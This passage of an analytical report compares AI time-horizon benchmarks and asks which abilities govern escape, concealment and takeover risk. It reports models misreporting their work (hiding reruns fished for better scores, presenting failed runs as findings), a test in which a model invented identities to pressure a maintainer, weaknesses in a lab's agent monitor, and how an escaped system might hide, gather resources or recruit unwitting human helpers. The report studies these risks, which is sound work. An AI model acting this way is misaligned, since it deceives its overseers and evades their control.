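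AI systems plausibly gain these abilities in this order. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every run it finished, but it couldn't match a human training method that it had probably memorized. AI agents were also involved in a real hacking incident concerning OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and METR investigated how the agents behaved and worked together. But Cotra considers METR's report on research speed a much more important update about AI risk than that attack.

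If a system's developer were no better defended than Zero Energy, the leading models would already have passed the hacking threshold. Concealment would then be the later threshold, so it would govern. If the developer were better defended, models might reach the concealment threshold first, and hacking would govern instead.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. In Epoch AI's test, Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out, so someone who read only the write-ups would have been misled. But the models' working records showed that both had recognized the problem, and Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

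So the models gave misleading accounts of their work but left the evidence where overseers could find it. A developer that reads the records has an advantage if its monitoring works. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

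What a system could do after it escaped is harder to judge, but it could probably steal data or money, disrupt services and copy itself to poorly guarded machines. Doing more would require computers, income and physical help, and its weakness at computer use would make these harder to obtain.

An escaped system would also fall behind over time. If the time horizon of developers' best models doubled every four months, a system that couldn't improve itself would have a horizon one-eighth as long as theirs after a year. Defenders could use the newer models to look for it and repair the flaws it relied on. To keep up, it would have to find the computing power for large experiments and do AI research, which this argument assumes it can't yet automate.

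A patient system could avoid these difficulties by staying where it was, hiding its aims and doing useful work while its developer supplied the computers and built the abilities it lacked. Lifland and colleagues think companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and warn that using a misaligned one to develop better AI would put people in an extremely bad position.

This is a good reply in favor of concealment, but it means the route also requires research. Hacking ability alone is therefore more likely to determine when the first serious escape happens than when a takeover happens. An exception would be a society so poorly defended that an escaped system could take what it needed before anyone organized a response.

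Repeated escapes would count against this answer if the copies soon ran out of money or computers and people shut them down. Systems that could automate research but still couldn't hide from their overseers in realistic tests would also count against it. An escaped system that survived for months and increased its resources without help from people who knew what it was would be strong evidence in favor.

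### The slowest ordinary skills

The argument for ordinary skills starts from AI's dependence on people, who provide nearly all of the electricity, chips, repairs, legal permission and customers that AI systems need. As long as people provide these, they can refuse to cooperate. If AI acquires the necessary physical and institutional skills last, people will probably keep some control until AI is good enough at all of them.

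Office work is some way from that point. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Because this is an average grade, an employer couldn't necessarily hand over 65% of the tasks. Physical work is probably further behind, judging by the slow growth METR found in time horizons for driving.

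The argument largely holds for gradual disempowerment, because the work AI can't do keeps institutions dependent on people. Office work and management might govern the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and physical skills might govern the worse one.

Takeover is different, because people's leverage only helps if they notice the danger, know which work to withhold and can tolerate the consequences of withholding it. A government that relied on AI to pay pensions, run hospitals and defend its networks might decide that a shutdown would do too much harm, even if people still operated every power station. People and the AI would then depend on each other, and the AI's weakness at repairs wouldn't give people much control.

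Mowshowitz distinguishes a visible takeover from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The skills AI is slowest to acquire might determine when it could survive without people, but the point of no return could come much earlier. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. That is very little time to replace human workers with robots, so a takeover that soon would have to rely on people for physical work.

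An AI system could fill some gaps by paying or deceiving people. Agents can already post jobs on RentAHuman, though there is little evidence that many workers have completed them. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's account of an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The test shows that a model can try to manipulate a person who is in its way, but not that this works reliably.

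The more helpers a plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will report the system. If each helper independently has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, a plan with 20 helpers would go unreported 36% of the time, and a plan with 100 helpers less than 1% of the time. If the jobs looked so harmless that the chance fell to 0.5%, the plan with 100 helpers would go unreported 61% of the time. A system might therefore manage a break-in or a few equipment repairs this way if it could split the work into ordinary-looking jobs.

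Running a country's farms, factories and power stations takes millions of people, and no AI system could keep all of them unaware for long. But an AI that controlled a government or several large companies could employ them, and many might keep working because they needed the money or because nobody else stopped. Mass refusal could still defeat the AI if people could coordinate, but AI time horizons don't measure that ability.

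The slowest skills may thus well govern the worst forms of gradual disempowerment and any outcome in which AI must survive without people, but they probably don't govern the start of a takeover. It would be evidence against the broader claim if an institution tried to withdraw an AI system and couldn't, even though people still did the physical work, or if an AI-directed project got people to do a large amount of work they would have refused if they had understood it. If such projects kept failing because workers asked questions or reported them, the case for human leverage would be stronger.

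### Where the three answers agree

All three answers depend on how soon AI can automate research. The earlier automation comes and the more widely its effects spread, the shorter the period in which a system could escape but not improve itself, and the shorter the period in which people are indispensable. METR's estimate of the speed-up is therefore important evidence even for someone who thinks hacking or physical work governs the risk.

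The answers are also partly compatible, because they fit different events. Hacking could govern when the first serious escape happens, research when AI systems become powerful enough to take over, and physical skills when they no longer need people. Someone who worries mainly about losing the ability to correct a mistake should care most about the point of no return, which could come before AI systems have any of the physical skills.

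On each account, some of the most important abilities, such as research judgment, concealment and persuasion, are among the hardest to measure in hours. A longer horizon on well-specified software tasks would make all of these abilities more worrying, but it wouldn't show that a system had any of them.

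## What a single headline horizon gets wrong and gets right

METR began testing some of these hard-to-measure abilities in November 2026. The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and put the headline horizon at about a working week. On tasks whose answers a program can check, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with 4.3 months on the suite METR introduced in January. On tasks that called for judgment, the models did worse than people.

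The horizon's level is less certain than its growth rate because, as in January, METR estimated how long people take on most of the longest tasks instead of timing them.

### Tasks that call for judgment

METR chose judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one of them, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models had still improved at this task, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." A design can evidently pass METR's bar even if its researchers wouldn't use it. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

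Feedback on work that relies on judgment is slow or unclear. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so developers can't train models on thousands of marked attempts as they do in mathematics. Progress is hard to measure for the same reason, so judgment has no doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

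A model can therefore advance much further in one part of AI research than in another. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Much of the evidence came from a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

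The headline suite may also overstate models' ability on the tasks it does contain. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original suite, had public solutions that models could have seen in training. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin considers more realistic. Both figures are for the old suite, and the second is for models far weaker than today's. They are reasons to adjust the headline horizon downward, but we can't tell from them by how much.

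### Work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe something closer to real research, because their employees give AI agents tasks all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

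If both kinds of task took people equally long, that difference would imply a 16-fold difference in horizon, using METR's usual slope of 0.6. A single horizon for "AI research" would then average over abilities that differ more from each other than some domains do.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some components of it.

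Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that the headline horizon is badly misleading. He compares 80% horizons on work inside the two companies with 80% horizons on METR's scale, which he estimates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same model, the estimate on METR's scale is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam puts the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

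The two larger ratios compare different models, so they exaggerate the gap between benchmarks and real work. The 26.7-hour figure also looks high, because with METR's usual slope it corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, more than three times the 40-hour working week that METR reported in November. With the same slope, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's internal figure and 53 times Google's. These ratios are fairly close to Naam's for matched models.

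The gap is smaller at 50% reliability. If OpenAI's two figures describe the same kinds of tasks and models, and a typical two-to-four-hour task takes 2.8 hours, then one curve should pass through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours. That curve has a slope of 0.4 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's 40-hour horizon is about 19 times as long.

The same curve predicts success on about one in five tasks that take 24 working hours. This helps to reconcile the 12 minutes with an earlier, more optimistic OpenAI post from September, because a system can do some tasks of that length and still fail at most of them. That post, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title, announced that the company had an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a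 few days.

Impossible tasks could explain part of the remaining gap, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. METR builds its tasks to be solvable, but an employee may ask for something that nobody could do with the data or access available. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 1/25 of its 50% horizon on the solvable tasks, rather than the 1/5 it would be if every task were solvable. This would account for a factor of five in the 80% comparison, but would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third.

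The biggest adjustment may come from whose time counts, since METR times newcomers. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to researchers who know the company's code, a two-hour task there might take one of METR's contractors 10 to 36 hours, going by the 5- to 18-fold difference on METR's own code. The table shows how much each choice changes the gap:

| What we compare with OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio |
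|---|---|
| Best model on 1 September, at 80% (Naam) | 133 |
| Same model, at 80% (Naam) | 33 |
| METR's November figure, at 80% (calculated) | 40 |
| METR's November figure, at 50% (calculated) | 19 |
| The same, with staff time converted to contractor time | 1 to 4 |

The last row shows that the two horizons may be in different units, but it depends on only a handful of problems from one code base, so it doesn't show that the gap is an illusion. The staff's own time is the right standard for a system that is supposed to replace OpenAI's researchers, and the headline horizon probably overstates how close it is to doing so. A newcomer's time is the fairer comparison when a system is breaking into a network it has never seen.

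Scoring differs too. A program marks most of METR's tasks, whereas a colleague may reject code that runs correctly but is hard to maintain.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, it would be more serious than any error in the horizon's level. But four months at one company is a short record, and the tasks may have changed. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If this year's two-hour tasks are harder than last year's, a horizon measured on them will grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

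### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems in the tests on its own staff's work by giving every model the same tasks. Hong and colleagues stress that the top average of 65% in October is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

One mistake shows why a high partial score can mean little. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with token budgets so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed it, but the report would have misled a reader who trusted it.

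The November round added newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index, so nobody could have predicted this gap from their index scores alone.

Epoch AI's tasks have no time horizon, so we can't say how far they are from METR's working week. The selection of tasks also makes AI look worse over time, because removing tasks once AI can do them means the test will keep showing that AI falls short, even as AI takes over more of the job. For example, after Claude Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, Epoch AI removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work.

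### Ways the headline horizon can be too low

When a model saturates the suite by solving almost every task in it, the measured horizon is too low. Cotra gives examples from early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had converted a very large game to run on a different system, projects that would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than you would expect from a 12-hour horizon.

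The projects were unusually well specified, so they don't show that the true horizon on ordinary software work was months. Cotra doubted that METR could make enough new tasks to measure the leading models through the end of the year. METR did extend the suite in November, but it warned in the title of its update that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

The best models may also be missing from the chart. METR's results page covers public models, and METR warns that limited capacity can delay measurements or lead it to skip a model. METR recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about a third in that time. At the same rate, an internal model six months ahead of the public ones would have a horizon about three times as long.

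This matters most for automated research and escape, because both could begin inside an AI developer before the public sees the model. Outside evaluators can sometimes look at internal models, as METR did at Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions limit what readers can learn from that assessment.

Larger token budgets would raise the figure further, as they did for hacking. Horizons in some domains, such as mathematics and possibly hacking, are also longer than the headline horizon. Treating the headline horizon as a ceiling for every ability would mean underestimating the systems most likely to break out.

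We can't correct for all this with a single discount, because the headline horizon can be too high for one purpose and too low for another, even for the same system. It probably overstates a system's readiness to run research on its own and understates what an unreleased model with a large budget could do to a computer network.

### The case for one number

One argument for a single number is that AI abilities tend to rise together. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why a general index is useful. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra's scores for mathematics, software and general ability are within six points of each other, or about four months of progress on Epoch AI's scale. So we can make a decent guess about a model's mathematical ability from its release date and how it compares with other models in software.

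Growth rates vary less across domains than the horizons themselves. For example, the horizon for computer use is far shorter than the one for software but has grown at a similar rate. The growth rate also stayed the same when METR changed its task suite. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was 196 days with both the old and new suites, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

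If the horizons in two domains double at the same rate, the headline horizon can be used to track both. Suppose the headline horizon is 40 hours, measured on software, while the computer-use horizon is one hour and a route needs eight hours of computer use. Computer use is then three doublings short. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, AI systems will cross the threshold when the headline horizon reaches 320 hours, and nobody has to measure computer use again to know that. But if the computer-use horizon doubles only every six months, the crossing will take 18 months, and the headline horizon will have reached 1,280 hours by then. The headline horizon can therefore stand in for computer use only as long as someone checks that the two are still growing at the same rate.

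Readers of Witkin's essay defended the graph on similar grounds. One replied that the values on the vertical axis matter less than the steady exponential growth. Another recalled that some skeptics had expected the trend to stay confined to software, and argued that METR's study of other domains had probably proved them wrong. Witkin answers that the errors may vary with task length. If specialists would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's engineers did, but the short tasks only slightly faster, the true growth would be slower than measured.

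There is also evidence that recent acceleration has been uneven. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark on which models had no external tools, but it could easily have missed a change because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. If so, the headline horizon has become a worse measure of progress on those tasks as its own growth has sped up.

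Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the horizon's steps may be unequal. That is a good reason not to treat a doubling of the horizon as a doubling of danger, but it doesn't rule out using the horizon to estimate when other things are likely to happen, which doesn't require equal steps.

A single number also lets anyone check old forecasts, because METR has published comparable estimates for models going back to GPT-2. With a dozen numbers, people can more easily pick whichever one suits their argument.

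### A short profile instead

An evaluator could keep the headline horizon and publish a short profile beside it. For each domain, the profile would list the level, reliability, growth and budget, and the distance to a stated threshold. Here is a rough version from the figures available in early December 2026:

| Domain | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doubling time | Budget | Threshold at 50% | Doublings left |
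|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, checkable tasks | 40 hours | 8 hours | 3.6 months | METR's limit per run | 167 hours | 2.1 |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI | 2 hours | 12 minutes | Disputed | The company's normal use | 167 hours | 6.3 |
| Hacking | At least 40 hours | At least 8 hours | 4.7 months | 2.5 million tokens | 15,000 hours | At most 8.6 |
| Computer use | 55 minutes | 11 minutes | About 4 months | Anthropic's own setup | 8 hours | 3.1 |
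| Reasoning without written steps | 15 to 40 minutes | 1 to 3 minutes | 9 months or less | One answer, nothing written | 1 hour | 0.6 to 2 |
| Persuasion | None | None | None | None | None | Unknown |

The thresholds are the weakest part. The 167 hours are METR's milestone of a month's work, which is a much higher bar when the people being timed know the code. The 15,000 hours come from Dean's poll about escaping from a well-defended data center. The eight hours and the one hour are illustrative assumptions. Anyone publishing a profile would have to say who chose each threshold and why, and readers who disagreed could substitute their own.

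Even this rough version contains information that the headline horizon doesn't. Hacking has a horizon at least as long as software's, but it is much further from its threshold. At the listed rates, AI systems would cross the software threshold in about 7 months, the computer-use threshold in about 13 and the hacking threshold in at most 40. The blank row shows that a route to takeover depends on an ability nobody has measured this way.

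A profile should also give the slope, which lets readers work out the horizon at any reliability they care about. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes a formula for this. With the slope β stated per doubling, as in this report, it becomes:

horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(0.69/β)

For p = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.2, which gives the 8 hours in the first row. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon, so that readers can see whether human time predicts difficulty on those tasks.

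### What a profile would cost

The cost depends mainly on how many tasks each domain needs and how long people take to do them. GDPx, the test of professional work by Kan and colleagues, reports results for 11 domains from chip design to law. It has 206 tasks from 14 partner organizations, or about 19 per domain. If all 19 were as long as a model's horizon and the slope were 0.6, chance alone could put the estimated horizon off by a factor of three in either direction. Reducing that to a factor of two would take about 45 tasks. Running the model more often on the same tasks wouldn't help much, since models tend to fail the same ones each time.

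People are the expensive part. Witkin reports that METR paid the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for success and speed, and infers that it had about three successful attempts per task. At $100 an hour in total, with three people for each of 45 tasks, the timing would cost roughly:

| Domain | Typical task | Hours of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 hours | 5,400 | $540,000 |
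| Hacking | 40 hours | 5,400 | $540,000 |
| Computer use | 55 minutes | 124 | $12,000 |
| Reasoning without written steps | 30 minutes | 68 | $7,000 |

The total is about $1.1 million, not counting the cost of building tasks or paying for failed attempts. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) estimated that each of its workstreams could usefully spend about $5 million in 2026. Running the AI systems on 45 tasks, six times each, would add only about $45,000 at $168 a run, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's Zero Energy network cost.

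Almost all of the timing cost comes from the two domains with long horizons. Timing people is cheap in the domains where AI is still weak, although building realistic tasks there may not be, as *OSWORLD 2.0* showed. An evaluator with little money could still learn a lot by measuring the computer-use horizon twice a year and leaving the software horizon to METR.

Timing people on software tasks will soon be slow as well as expensive. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, tasks at the frontier will become ten times as long each year, and timing people on them will become ten times as expensive. In about 14 months, a task as long as the horizon would take a person 3.6 months of full-time work, and by the time they finished, the horizon would have doubled again. Evaluators will have to rely on estimated times, or on measures that don't require a person to do the whole task first.
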